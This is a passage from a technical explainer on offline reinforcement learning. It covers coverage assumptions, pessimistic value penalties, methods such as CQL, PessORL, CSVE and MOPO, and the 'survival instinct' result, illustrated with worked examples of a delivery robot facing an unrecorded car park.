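Jiang and Xie show that a pessimistic algorithm's return falls short of the comparison policy's by an amount at most proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of recorded transitions. The same bound therefore requires four times as much data when C is 4 as when C is 1. The comparison policy can combine a good turn from one run with good parking from another if the data cover both, so it doesn't have to be the policy that produced the data. It also doesn't have to be the best policy.

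Without pessimism, the standard guarantee needs the data to cover every policy the algorithm might consider, which is usually unrealistic. If each of three actions leads to a different state at each of 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion possible paths, and no dataset distribution can cover all of them with a C below that number. Requiring only single-policy coverage makes guarantees possible for ordinary, narrow datasets.

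But the guarantee still concerns an average, and a state can meet the coverage condition without appearing in the dataset. Suppose a wheel slip puts the robot in the car park on one step in a million, both in the data distribution and under the comparison policy. The ratio there is 1, which counts as excellent coverage, yet a dataset of 100,000 independent transitions has about a 90% chance of containing no such state. The return bound can still hold because such a rare state has little effect on the average.

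CQL's guarantee of safe policy improvement is similar. Kumar and colleagues bound how far the expected return of CQL's policy in the real environment can fall below that of the behavior policy. The bound averages the sampling error over the states that CQL's policy visits in an empirical model built from the recorded transitions. The car park may be absent from that model, but the sampling error includes its possible effect on the return. For example, if 3,000 independent attempts at one maneuver never ended in the car park, the true chance of ending there is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. The records therefore give an upper bound on the probability that the maneuver leads to the car park, but contain no information about what the robot should do there.

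### Two environments with the same data

Some problems of this kind can't be solved from data alone. Suppose two environments are identical except in a car park, which the data never include. A robot there can stop or drive on. In the first environment, stopping is safe and driving on causes a crash. In the second, a truck that the robot's sensors don't detect is reversing toward it, so stopping causes a crash and driving on is safe. The state looks the same to the robot in both.

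Each possible dataset is equally likely in both environments. A given learning algorithm, even a randomized one, therefore has the same probability q of producing a robot that stops in both. The chance of a crash on entering the car park is 1 − q in the first environment and q in the second. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is one half or more. An algorithm with q = 1/2 has a crash probability of one half in both environments, and no algorithm can guarantee a lower one.

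The worst-case crash probability can be higher when there are more actions. Suppose there are ten actions and ten possible environments, and a different action is the only safe one in each environment. A policy's crash probabilities across the ten environments then add up to 9, so at least one of them is 90% or more. Collecting more data from the same source doesn't help, and neither does a more pessimistic critic, because all ten environments lead to the same critic.

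The return bound can nevertheless hold in both environments. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps and earns up to 100 points, and a crash in the car park loses 50. A theorem guarantees that the learned policy's average return is within 0.5 points of that of a comparison policy that never goes there. If the robot enters the car park in one run out of a thousand and always takes the harmful action, the crashes reduce its average return by 0.05 points, a tenth of the loss the theorem allows.

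The guarantee limits how often the robot can enter the car park. It has to hold in both environments, and in at least one of them half or more of the visits end in a crash. If entering the car park brings no extra reward, an entry rate of p lowers the expected return by at least p × ½ × 50 points. This loss can't exceed 0.5 points, so p can be at most 2%. The guarantee, like the theorem that pessimism keeps policies within the support of the data, is about avoidance. It doesn't restrict what the robot does when it does enter the car park.

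The argument is about the worst case, so it doesn't imply that trained robots crash half the time. In real environments, stopping and driving on are not equally likely to be rewarded, and a network may generalize sensibly from similar places. A designer may also know of an action that is safe in both environments, such as calling an operator who can respond in time. But that knowledge comes from outside the dataset or from an assumption about how unseen states resemble recorded ones.

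### When structure covers unseen states

Assumptions of this kind are common in the theory, and some of them do extend guarantees to states that never appear in the data. Jin and colleagues study linear environments, in which a known list of features φ(s, a) describes each state-action pair, and both the expected reward and the transition probabilities are linear in those features. The penalty is then

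Γ(s, a) = b · √( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ ),

where b is a scaling factor and Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the recorded pairs, plus the identity matrix. The penalty is small when the data contain many examples in the feature directions that the new pair uses, even if the pair itself is new.

Suppose there are three features, and the data contain 99 transitions with features (1, 0, 0) and 99 with features (0, 1, 0). A recorded pair has a penalty of 0.1b. A pair with features (0.6, 0.8, 0) also has a penalty of 0.1b, although it is not in the data. A pair with features (0, 0, 1) has a penalty of b, ten times as large, because the data contain no information about the third feature.

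The two-environment argument fails for the new pair because linearity determines its expected reward and transition probabilities from those of the recorded pairs. If the recorded pairs have expected rewards of 0.5 and 0.25, the new pair's expected reward must be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.5. Two linear environments that match on the recorded pairs must therefore match on the new pair, though they can still differ in anything that depends on the third feature.

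Jin and colleagues also prove a version for smooth environments, which uses a kernel function to measure the similarity between two state-action pairs. Suppose the data consist of 99 copies of one pair, and identical pairs have a similarity of 1. With the regularization constant set to about 1, the penalty is 10% of its maximum at the recorded pair, 45% at a pair with similarity 0.9, and 87% at a pair with similarity 0.5. The data therefore give much less support to pairs that are only moderately similar to the recorded one.

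Feature coverage can be much easier to achieve than coverage of individual states. Jiang and Xie explain that the feature coverage coefficient can be finite when the ordinary ratio C is infinite. In the linear case, covering a single policy's average feature vector can be enough to estimate that policy's return. They note that this weaker condition guarantees only an accurate average return. The Q-function can give the right J(π) and still be wrong in many individual states, because errors at different states may cancel. Accuracy across a chosen set of states requires stronger coverage.

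Broad feature coverage isn't sufficient without an assumption about the environment. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) describes a result for problems where the data span all feature directions and every policy's Q-function is exactly linear. In the worst case, an algorithm still needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as (d/2)ᴴ, where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps. With ten features and 20 steps, (d/2)ᴴ is about 95 trillion. This happens because a backup may produce a nonlinear function, and the resulting errors can multiply from step to step.

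Che lists which combinations of assumptions allow learning from an amount of data that grows only polynomially with the number of features, steps and actions and with the required accuracy. In the table below, "realizable" means that the chosen class of functions contains the true Q-function, and "complete" means that the backup of any function in the class is also in the class.

| Assumption about values or environment | Coverage | Data | Manageable amount of data? |
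|---|---|---|---|
| Realizable for every policy | All feature directions | Any | No |
| Realizable for every policy | Every policy | Any | No |
| Realizable for every policy | Every policy | Complete runs | Yes |
| Complete | Every policy | Any | Yes |
| Linear environment | One policy | Complete runs | Yes |
| Complete, with linear and deterministic rewards | One policy | Any | Yes |
| Realizable for one policy | One policy | Complete runs | No |

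The second and third rows differ because isolated transitions can include situations that no policy could reach. Che gives the example of a cleaning robot that someone placed on a shelf for some of the recordings. The algorithm can't detect that such states are irrelevant, and their values can corrupt the values of other states. Che also identifies an open case, in which the data come from complete runs and cover one policy, and the function class is realizable for every policy. Che suspects that these conditions are sufficient, but nobody had proved it when the tutorial appeared.

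These positive results depend on the features being correct. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, warns that applying linear guarantees to arbitrary features from a deep network can give false confidence. If a network gives the car park the same features as the loading bay, the formula counts the car park as well covered. This helps when the two places work alike, but it is dangerous if only one of them has traffic.

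### Starting somewhere else

All of these return guarantees depend on where runs begin. Suppose that, in both the data and the original guarantee, the robot starts in the loading bay on 90% of runs and in a side corridor on 10%. After deployment, operators start it in the side corridor half the time. If the learned policy was within 0.5 points of the best policy under the original mixture, it can fall up to 2.5 points short under the new one, because side-corridor starts are now five times as common. Loading-bay starts don't raise this limit because they are now less common.

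If the operators start the robot in a place that had probability zero under the original mixture, the same calculation gives no limit, because the policy could perform badly from that place without affecting the original average. As Jiang and Xie's definition implies, a guarantee for the new starting distribution needs data that cover the comparison policy's whole path from the new starting points, not just the points themselves.

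This matters especially for the car park, because a policy can satisfy its return guarantee by almost never going there and still be useless to someone who starts the robot there. In the earlier example, the robot entered the car park once in a thousand runs, and crashes there reduced the average return by 0.05 points per run. If 30% of runs start there under the same policy and end in the same 50-point loss, the average reduction is 15 points.

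Jin and colleagues also assume that the records come from the environment in which the policy will operate. If someone installs a barrier in the corridor after data collection, or people start pushing the robot in new ways, the guarantee no longer applies, even if the robot starts from the same places. The guarantees therefore account for unseen states that a robot reaches through its own actions or ordinary chance, but not for those it reaches because of new starting places or new disturbances.

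### How one departure can spoil a run

The worst-case bound for imitation allows about H²ε mistakes in a run of H steps. It grows with the square of H because, as Levine and colleagues explain, supervised learning guarantees the low error rate ε only on states from the data distribution.

Suppose the robot has made no mistakes before step t. It has at most a probability ε of making its first mistake at that step. From then on, the worst case counts every remaining step as a mistake. There are H − t + 1 of these, including step t. Adding up over all steps gives at most

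ε · (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = ε · H(H + 1)/2

mistakes per run. With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, this is about 5.

The quadratic growth comes from assuming that the robot never recovers. If it always returned to familiar states after no more than five mistakes, the total would be at most about 100 × 0.001 × 5 = 0.5. The total can therefore be far below the bound in an environment where small errors correct themselves. For example, a corridor with walls that guide the robot back to its route is safer than an open car park.

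Levine and colleagues present the example as a warning, since it concerns imitation, not offline reinforcement learning. The warning seems reasonable for all four methods. An offline algorithm has to infer good actions from rewards, which is harder than receiving them as labels, and it has no more information about unseen states than the imitator does. However, the calculation counts all wrong actions, including harmless ones. For example, a policy that stops unnecessarily in the car park would make a mistake at every remaining step without hurting anyone.

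### How closely the methods follow the theory

The algorithms used in practice only partly match those in these theorems. CQL limits values with a penalty during training, while the pessimistic algorithms with guarantees under single-policy coverage either subtract a valid error bound or choose the lowest estimate consistent with the data. Che points out that the second kind of algorithm keeps its estimate within a small region around the ordinary fitted value, but CQL doesn't. CQL's penalty can therefore shift values much further than the uncertainty in the data justifies, which fits the extremely low values it produces with some settings.

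TD3+BC uses the lower of two critics' estimates, and Che shows that this is also a form of penalty:

min(Q₁, Q₂) = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − |Q₁ − Q₂|/2.

If the critics give 12 and 2, their average is 7, the penalty is 5 and the result is 2. Disagreement between two networks is easy to compute, but it isn't a valid uncertainty quantifier. If both critics output 12 for an action worth 0, the penalty is zero and the error is 12. The theorem for pessimistic value iteration requires a penalty of at least 12 here. Kumar and colleagues note that methods based on estimated uncertainty had generally performed poorly in offline reinforcement learning, because they need very accurate uncertainty estimates.

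Steier describes coverage as the "binding constraint" on offline learning. When the coverage ratio is infinite, no algorithm can consistently improve on existing behavior without further assumptions, however simple the environment. He also considers the theory for misspecified function classes poorly developed. This is a serious limitation for neural networks, because usually nobody can check whether a network's function class meets the conditions in the proofs. He recommends estimating coverage before deployment and withholding the policy if coverage is poor. This check protects against a policy that is poorly supported overall, but a policy can pass it and still respond arbitrarily to a rare state missing from the records.

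## Why a low value estimate does not select a cautious action

Some methods lower the critic's values in states like the car park. This does not necessarily change what the robot does there, because lowering the values of all actions by the same amount leaves their ranking unchanged. The same is true of the uniform overestimates that van Hasselt and colleagues considered.

Let c(s) be a penalty that depends on the state but not on the action. For any two actions a and b,

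[Q(s, a) − c(s)] − [Q(s, b) − c(s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b).

Subtracting the same penalty from the value of every action in state s doesn't change which action has the highest value. It also doesn't change the action probabilities of a policy that samples in proportion to exp Q(s, a), because every exponential shrinks by the same factor. The penalty doesn't cancel in the states that come before s, because usually only some of the actions there lead to s.

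### A penalty of 10 in the car park

Let U be the car park and A the familiar spot just outside its door. At U, the critic estimates a value of 2.0 for stopping and 3.1 for accelerating. At A, the robot can drive into U for a reward of 1 or take a safe alternative worth 2. The discount factor is 0.9, and the penalty at U is 10.

| State and action | Value before the penalty | Value after the penalty |
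|---|---|---|
| U: stop | 2.0 | −8.0 |
| U: accelerate | 3.1 | −6.9 |
| A: drive into U | 1 + 0.9 × 3.1 = 3.79 | 1 + 0.9 × (−6.9) = −5.21 |
| A: safe alternative | 2 | 2 |

Without the penalty, the robot drives into the car park and accelerates. With it, the robot stays out, but still accelerates if somebody pushes it in. Any penalty above about 1.99 changes the choice at A, but no penalty of this kind, however large, changes the choice at U. The penalty also has only a limited effect on earlier states. The best value at A falls only from 3.79 to 2, because the robot has an alternative there, so the value one step earlier falls by at most 1.61.

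The critic can underestimate every action at U and still rank the worst one highest. Suppose stopping has a true value of 0 and accelerating causes a crash, with a true value of −50. With a penalty of 60, the estimates are −58 for stopping and −56.9 for accelerating. Both are below the true values, as intended in a pessimistic method, but accelerating has the higher estimate.

A theorem by Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, gives the same result. It bounds the loss from choosing the option with the highest estimated score:

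loss ≤ (true value of the best option − highest estimate) + largest overestimate.

Without a penalty, the bound at U is (0 − 3.1) + 53.1 = 50. With a penalty of 60, it is (0 + 56.9) − 6.9 = 50. The bound stays the same because lowering every estimate by 60 raises the first term by 60 and lowers the second, the largest overestimate, by 60. Buckman and colleagues apply the theorem to whole policies, where pessimism helps because policies differ in how often they visit poorly recorded states. A penalty that depends only on the state is the same for every action at U, so it does not distinguish between them.

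### How the penalty reaches familiar states

The change at A depends on a backup that uses the value of U. This backup can come from a recorded transition, for example from a run in which the operators stopped recording just as the robot entered the car park, or from a learned model that predicts that driving through the door leads to U. If neither exists, no backup would carry the penalty at U to A, whether the penalty is 10 or 10,000. The network's shared weights might still change the value at A, but not in a guaranteed direction.

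Sims and colleagues tested a remedy that relies on this kind of link. Their method, RAVL, trains several critics and uses their lowest estimate of the next state's value in each target. The critics disagree most at states that appear only at the end of a simulated run, so values there fall, and backups pass the reduction on to earlier states. On a Hopper dataset, with the true environment in place of a learned model, methods that penalize only model uncertainty scored 6.1 and RAVL scored 107.2 (a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100). In their simple test environment, correcting the values of 0.4% of states fixed learning. A few values at the edge of the data can therefore determine how a policy behaves in the middle of it, which is why such penalties matter for avoidance.

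### Ties under tabular pessimism

Pessimistic value iteration with a separate entry for each state-action pair gives every action at U a value of 0, which removes even the differences between them. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyzes a close relative called VI-LCB (value iteration with lower confidence bounds), which repeats the update

Q(s, a) ← max{ r(s, a) + γ · (estimated value of the next state) − b(s, a), 0 }.

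Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9. For a pair with no data, the penalty b is slightly more than 10. The first two terms add up to at most 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the result is always 0.

The analysis assumes that the algorithm knows the reward function, but even if accelerating has a known reward of 1 and stopping a known reward of 0, the penalty makes their value estimates equal. If the code breaks ties by taking the first entry, the robot takes whichever of these actions the programmer listed first.

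MOReL sends every uncertain state-action pair to a HALT state, which produces near-ties between actions. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a recent version in which HALT has a reward of 0. If every action at U is uncertain, they all lead to HALT, and their values differ only in the predicted reward for the current step. The agent then accelerates if the model predicts a slightly higher immediate reward for accelerating. MOReL's large negative reward for HALT lowers all these values equally, so it doesn't change their order.

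### Actors that run without the critic

When an actor network chooses the actions, the critic's ranking of actions at U may have no effect, even if it is perfect. Suppose the critic correctly assigns 0 to stopping and −50 to accelerating. TD3+BC, IQL and the basic continuous version of CQL train their actors only at recorded states and don't use the critic after deployment, so these values aren't used to train the actor or to choose its action at U. The actor could learn to stop at U only by generalizing from other states.

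Lowering values at unseen states and training a policy at those states are thus separate steps. Mao and colleagues propose a method for the second. It adds noise to recorded states and uses a learned model to train the policy to return from the resulting states to valuable recorded ones.

### PessORL

Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with the Unknown*, introduced PessORL (pessimistic offline reinforcement learning) to deal with unfamiliar states directly. It keeps CQL's loss and adds the term

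ε · [ average over s from w, a from π of Q(s, a) − average over s in D, a from π of Q(s, a) ].

Here w is a distribution that favors unfamiliar states, and ε sets the strength of the penalty. The first average pushes values down at those states, and the second pushes them up at recorded ones. Li and colleagues find unfamiliar states by training five models of the environment and measuring how much the models' predictions disagree, averaged over the policy's actions. The distribution w also gives extra weight to states with high estimated values.

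This term lowers each action's value in proportion to how often the policy takes that action, so it is not quite a penalty of the form c(s). It penalizes the action the policy currently prefers the most, whether or not that action is dangerous. If the policy accelerates at U with probability 0.9, accelerating receives 90% of the penalty, which could eventually reverse the ranking. But if the policy stops with probability 0.9, stopping receives most of the penalty.

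With discrete actions, PessORL takes the highest-valued action, so it lowers only that action's value. If the values were stored in a table, the value of accelerating would fall from 3.1 to just below 2.0. Stopping would then have the highest value and start to fall too, and the two values would decrease roughly together. Which action finished with the higher value would depend on when training ended.

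Li and colleagues prove two main theorems. Theorem 4.1 states that V̂(s) ≤ V(s) for every state s, where V̂ is the learned value and V the true one. This is the basis for the abstract's claim of a lower bound "anywhere within the state space". The theorem assumes that the algorithm is given the exact rewards and transition probabilities, which would be enough to compute the best policy without any data. The theorem also sets an upper limit on ε, and the formula for this limit divides by the state's density in the data, which is zero at U.

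Li and colleagues concede that, with sampling error included, "it is impossible to bound the error outside the training dataset", because the data contain no rewards or transitions from there. Their corollary that includes sampling error covers only recorded states and actions. CQL's theorems have the same limit, although PessORL's loss includes unseen states.

Theorem 4.2 states that the average learned value is lower under w than over the data if ε is large enough. It compares two averages over states, so it doesn't rank the actions within any one state or even guarantee a low value in every unfamiliar state.

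The continuous version of PessORL trains its actor only at dataset states. Its Bellman error covers only recorded transitions, because its five models measure disagreement and don't generate new transitions. The reduced value at U can therefore enter a backup only if a recording ended there. Li and colleagues say that the low values help an agent avoid unfamiliar states or recover from them. Recovery is harder to explain than avoidance, because a robot in the car park would need to know which action leads back to the door. Low values in the car park and high values in the corridor don't identify that action, and no backup at U does either.

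The most relevant PessORL experiment uses two simulated mazes. The training data consist of about 1,000 expert runs, all from one starting point to one goal. In testing, the agent starts at a random point and must reach the same goal. Actions are discrete, so the agent chooses them directly from the critic's values, even in unseen states. PessORL earned a higher average return than CQL and the other methods in both mazes, over three random seeds.

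This result is some evidence that the penalty can improve behavior in unseen states, probably because of how the network generalizes. However, the test measures whether an agent reaches a goal from an unfamiliar point, not whether it limits harm there. An agent that drives quickly and happens to find its way scores well, while one that stops and waits for help scores badly.

PessORL scored higher than CQL on 22 of 24 standard tasks with simulated walking robots and a robotic hand. On Hopper data from a moderately good policy, it scored 76.4 against CQL's 63.0. Many of the other differences were smaller than the spread between seeds, and on HalfCheetah data from an expert, PessORL scored lower, 71.3 against 80.2. Li and colleagues suspect that overly low value estimates cause weak results on datasets with expert runs. These tests don't deliberately start the agent in a state outside the data.

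Li and colleagues also wanted to check whether PessORL leads to "a different behavior" in unfamiliar states. They subtracted the average value of dataset states from the highest value of any state, and found that PessORL kept this gap at or below zero on one Hopper dataset. The true maximum over all states can't be lower than an average over some of them, so they presumably estimated the maximum from a sample. More importantly, the measurement compares the values of states and doesn't include actions.

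### CSVE

Conservative state value estimation, or CSVE, applies its penalty to the state value V, which doesn't take an action as input. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the loss

loss of V = ½ · average over s in D of (target − V(s))² + α · [ average over s from w of V(s) − average over s in D of V(s) ],

where w is again the distribution of states to penalize. If d(s) is the density of s in the data and each state has its own table entry, the solution is

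V(s) ← target − α · ( w(s)/d(s) − 1 ).

With α = 10, the penalty lowers a state's value by 10 if the state is twice as common under w as in the data, as in the worked example. It raises the value by 5 if the state is half as common. The penalty does not include the action.

Chen and colleagues prove that, for large enough α, the average learned value under w is no higher than the average true value. The learned average over the data distribution can exceed the true one by at most a sampling-error term. They also show that the penalty widens the gap between the two averages, and they bound how far the new policy's return can fall below the behavior policy's. The basic result requires every state that w can select to have positive density in the data. The ratio w(s)/d(s) has a zero denominator at U, so the result doesn't apply there. Like Theorem 4.2 for PessORL, these results concern averages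 over states or whole runs.

The practical algorithm goes beyond this condition. A group of five networks learns to predict the next state, and CSVE penalizes the states they predict when the policy acts from a recorded state. Chen and colleagues describe the result as a "soft 'river' with low values encircling the dataset". Unlike PessORL, CSVE thereby has a direct link from A to U, provided the model predicts that the door leads there. The actor maximizes

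average over (s, a) in D of exp( k · (Q(s, a) − V(s)) ) · log π(a | s) + λ · average over s in D, a from π of [ r(s, a) + γ · V(s′) ],

where s′ is the model's prediction. At A, the second term includes the penalized value of U and trains the actor to turn away from the door. In the first term, lowering V(s) multiplies the weight of every action recorded at s by the same factor, so the penalty cancels there too.

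Both averages cover only dataset states, and Chen and colleagues stress that the extra term applies "strictly" to those states. CSVE therefore trains its actor to avoid unfamiliar states but does not train it to act in them. Chen and colleagues also point out that a state value "alone does not suffice" to derive a policy, because comparing actions requires either a Q-function or a model of where the actions lead.

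On 15 walking and running tasks, CSVE averaged 74.8, compared with 67.4 for CQL and 69.7 for IQL. On 12 tasks with a robotic hand, it averaged 53.8, compared with 40.3 for CQL and 47.6 for IQL. CSVE's results come from ten seeds, but Chen and colleagues took many of the other scores from earlier papers. To check whether CSVE's policy update explained the gain, they gave CQL a similar update. That version averaged only 60.6 on the walking and running tasks, so the gain seems to come at least partly from penalizing states.

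Which states the method penalizes also matters. In one variant, Chen and colleagues replaced the model's predictions with recorded states plus random noise. On one Hopper dataset, the score fell from 99.4 to between 18.4 and 46.1, depending on the amount of noise, while HalfCheetah scores on comparable data barely changed. Chen and colleagues suggest that noise works only when it covers the plausible states around the data. This fits the worked example, in which a penalty changes behavior at A only if an action there leads to the penalized state. All these experiments measure total return on standard tasks, so they can't show whether an actor stops or accelerates once it is outside the data.

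### Penalties that depend on the action

The ranking argument fails if the penalty differs between actions, and many methods do use such penalties. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the general form used in MOPO, a method that trains a policy inside a learned model:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where u(s, a) measures the model's uncertainty about the outcome of action a, and λ sets how much that uncertainty counts. MOPO subtracts the penalty from the reward at each step, but the effect is easiest to see if the penalty comes straight off the two values at U. With λ = 1 and an uncertainty of 0.5 for stopping and 3 for accelerating, stopping scores 1.5 and accelerating 0.1. The penalty has made the robot cautious at U itself, without anybody telling it that stopping is safe.

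This is the strongest case for expecting pessimism to produce caution, and it is physically plausible. A robot that stops stays roughly where it is, so the result is easy to predict, while one that accelerates may soon be somewhere quite different. But if stopping is the more uncertain action, it scores −1.0 and accelerating scores 2.6, so the penalty makes the dangerous choice look even better. A delivery robot may well produce such estimates, because its records contain plenty of driving and very few stops in the middle of a run.

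The agent stops only if λ times the difference in uncertainty exceeds 1.1, the original difference in value. The uncertainty estimates must therefore rank the actions correctly at a state with no data, and by a large enough margin. The more dangerous action must also be the more uncertain one. If every model wrongly predicts that the way ahead is clear, accelerating gets no penalty.

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) tested how well several uncertainty measures track a model's real prediction errors. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the measure ranks all errors in the right order and near 0 if it is uninformative. In the first test, they trained models on one dataset and evaluated them on data that other policies had collected with the same simulated robot. In the second, they trained policies without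 any penalty, picked the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed their actions in the real simulator.

| Uncertainty measure | HalfCheetah, other datasets | Hopper, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation across models | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between two models (used in MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
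| Largest predicted noise (used in MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| One model compared with the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The better measures are informative about errors on new data, although on HalfCheetah they became less reliable for the policies that exploited the model. Lu and colleagues also found that a good measure can indicate high certainty far from the data. That is reasonable if the model predicts well there, but it means that a penalty based on that measure doesn't reliably mark unfamiliar states.

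These correlations pool state-action pairs from many states, whereas caution depends on comparing actions within one state. Suppose there are three states with two actions each, and the prediction errors are 1 and 2 in the first state, 11 and 12 in the second, and 21 and 22 in the third. If the uncertainty measure gives 2 and 1, then 12 and 11, then 22 and 21, it ranks the two actions wrongly in every state, yet its rank correlation with the errors is 0.83, slightly above the best figure in the table. Real measures are unlikely to be wrong in every state, but a high pooled correlation doesn't rule it out.

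Li and colleagues tested a variant of PessORL with an action-dependent penalty. They trained the critic as in CQL and had the actor maximize Q minus the models' disagreement about each state-action pair. The variant had lower returns than both CQL and PessORL on one Hopper and one Walker2d dataset. They blame imprecise uncertainty estimates and the difficulty of balancing the penalty against Q. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) likewise attributes performance losses and weak generalization in model-based methods to inaccurate uncertainty estimates. Neither source measures whether the estimates favor the safer action in an unseen state.

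A correct ranking must also affect which action the robot takes. Unless a designer specifies a fallback action in advance, either the robot must use the penalized critic to choose actions after deployment or the actor must train at states like U. Methods such as MOPO partly meet the second condition, because they train the actor on simulated runs that can reach states outside the dataset. But those runs start from recorded states and usually last only a few steps. If nobody recorded the robot near the car park, the runs may never get there, and the actor would have no training there when somebody pushes the robot through the door.

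## Theory and experiments on staying close to the data

A penalty on the car park can keep the robot out even if it doesn't change what the robot does inside. If the robot almost never went there, its behavior there would matter much less. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Li, Misra and colleagues (2023; a different group from the one that developed PessORL), provides the best evidence that pessimism can achieve this. They replaced the rewards in benchmark datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards, and trained policies on the altered data. Some of these policies walked well and rarely fell, although the altered rewards did not encourage either. Li and colleagues attribute this to a "survival instinct", the tendency of pessimism to favor policies that stay within the data over the long run.

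### Pessimism as a hidden constraint

Let c(s, a) be 1 if the data distribution gives a state-action pair probability zero, and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves this problem:

maximize the expected return under the recorded rewards, subject to: expected discounted total of c(s, a) = 0.

Pessimism keeps a policy close to the data even though no explicit constraint in the algorithm requires it. The data are consistent with every reward function that matches the recorded rewards and takes values between −R and 1 elsewhere. A pessimistic algorithm guards against the worst of these functions, so its policy does nearly as well as any well-covered policy under all of them. Li and colleagues call such an algorithm R-admissible, and R is larger for more pessimistic algorithms. One of these reward functions subtracts a large penalty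 λ for every step outside the data, so a policy can do well under it only if it rarely leaves the data.

A simplified calculation shows how rarely. Suppose a run lasts H steps, each recorded reward lies between −1 and 1, and some policy never leaves the data. That policy earns at least −H. A policy that leaves with probability p earns at most H − λp under the penalized rewards. If the learned policy falls short of the first one by at most e, then

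p ≤ 2H/λ + e/λ.

With H = 100 and λ = 20,000, the first term is 1%, and stronger pessimism reduces it further. The error e also grows with the penalty, so the second term depends on the amount of data. In Li and colleagues' bound for a version of MOReL, e/λ shrinks with the fourth root of the number of transitions, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. They did not try to make their bounds tight, and real algorithms may need much less data.

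The theorem bounds the probability of ever leaving the data in runs of fixed length. The version for infinite, discounted runs is weaker because it gives little weight to late departures. With γ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to leave at step 500 has a discounted departure measure of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

Unlike imitation, the constraint applies to whole runs. Suppose 80% of the recordings at a junction head for the car park door, where the operators stop recording, and 20% go to the loading bay and continue to the end. An imitator usually drives to the door. Each of its actions is familiar, but together they take it to the edge of the data. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm goes to the loading bay, because only that route keeps it in the data. Imitation would reliably stay in the data only under a stronger condition, for example if every recording were complete.

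### Assumptions and algorithms

The theorem needs several conditions:

- The data must cover the best policy for the task (single-policy coverage), and also the policy that solves the constrained problem.
- Runs must start inside the data. This follows from coverage, since a policy's starting states are among the states it visits.
- The recorded transitions must come from the environment in which the policy will operate.
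- Allowing a policy a tiny chance of leaving the data must not let it earn much more recorded reward. This always holds for runs of fixed length.
- The algorithm must be pessimistic enough, and it must actually find the policy that its objective favors. The theory ignores the difficulty of that search.

Li and colleagues show that versions of several algorithms are admissible when there are finitely many states and actions. These include ATAC and PSPI, which train the actor against a critic that assigns the policy low values while roughly fitting the data, as well as VI-LCB, PPI, PQI, ARMOR, CPPO, MOReL and MOPO. For MOPO, they only sketch the proof and assume that the penalty outside the data is about as large as the highest possible return.

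Li and colleagues' proofs do not cover BCQ, CQL, TD3+BC or IQL, the four best-known methods. They tested CQL and IQL, but not BCQ or TD3+BC. Any claim that these four methods have a survival instinct therefore rests on experiments or analogy.

### The grid world

Li and colleagues built a small example that shows the whole mechanism. An agent on a 5-by-5 grid has 20 steps to reach a key without touching lava. It can move forward, turn left or turn right. The reward is 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for every other action. The dataset has 500 runs, of which 100 follow the best path to the key and 400 touch the lava. Recording stops when a run touches the lava, while successful runs continue for all 20 steps, with the agent staying at the key once it gets there.

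Imitation copies the more common path and ends up in the lava, with an average return of −1.19. Pessimistic value iteration reaches the key and gets the best possible average return, 0.92. Its result is the same whether the recorded rewards are true, zero, random or negated.

In the zero-reward case, no recorded step earns anything, so runs differ only in the value the algorithm assigns to what comes after them. It assigns 0 to the end of a full-length run. A run that stopped at the lava ends in a state with no recorded action, and the algorithm gives that state the lowest value it allows, which is below zero. Backups carry this low value back one state at a time from the lava until they reach a state where the agent can turn toward the key.

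This is the same situation as at the car park door, where a recording stops and a neural critic may output 12 for what follows. The grid world avoids that danger by using a table, in which the programmer sets the missing values. Li and colleagues had to set them low enough that no sequence of wrong rewards could compensate for an early end. The example therefore shows that pessimism works when it covers the endpoint, which the losses of the four methods don't ensure.

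### Positive data bias

A policy that stays close to the data reaches the key only because the full-length runs in the data go there. Li and colleagues call this a positive data bias. They define a data distribution as 1/ε-positively biased for a set of reward functions if, for every reward function in the set, all policies that solve the constrained problem have a true return within ε of the best policy's. Policies that solve it only approximately may fall slightly further short.

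Such a bias can arise when recordings stop soon after something goes wrong, because long runs then tend to be good ones. This is a length bias. It can also arise when an expert produced all the data, because staying in the data then means acting like the expert. A bias also exists when the wrong rewards happen to rank the supported policies in the right order.

The bias can also be harmful. If the operators recorded only reckless driving, a strongly pessimistic robot would drive recklessly, and relabeling the runs with better rewards might not help, because cautious driving would still be outside the data. Li and colleagues give the same warning about social biases in datasets. Their claim that offline reinforcement learning is "intrinsically safe" applies only if every state in the data is safe and some safe policy can stay among those states.

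They also suggest estimating the bias by training an algorithm with each of the three kinds of wrong reward, taking the lowest true return J, and computing J*/(J* − J), where J* is an estimate of the best possible return. If J* is 100, a lowest return of 91.5 gives about 12, and a lowest return of 2.2 gives about 1.02. A benchmark with a high figure is a poor test of whether an algorithm uses rewards well.

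### Walking with the wrong rewards

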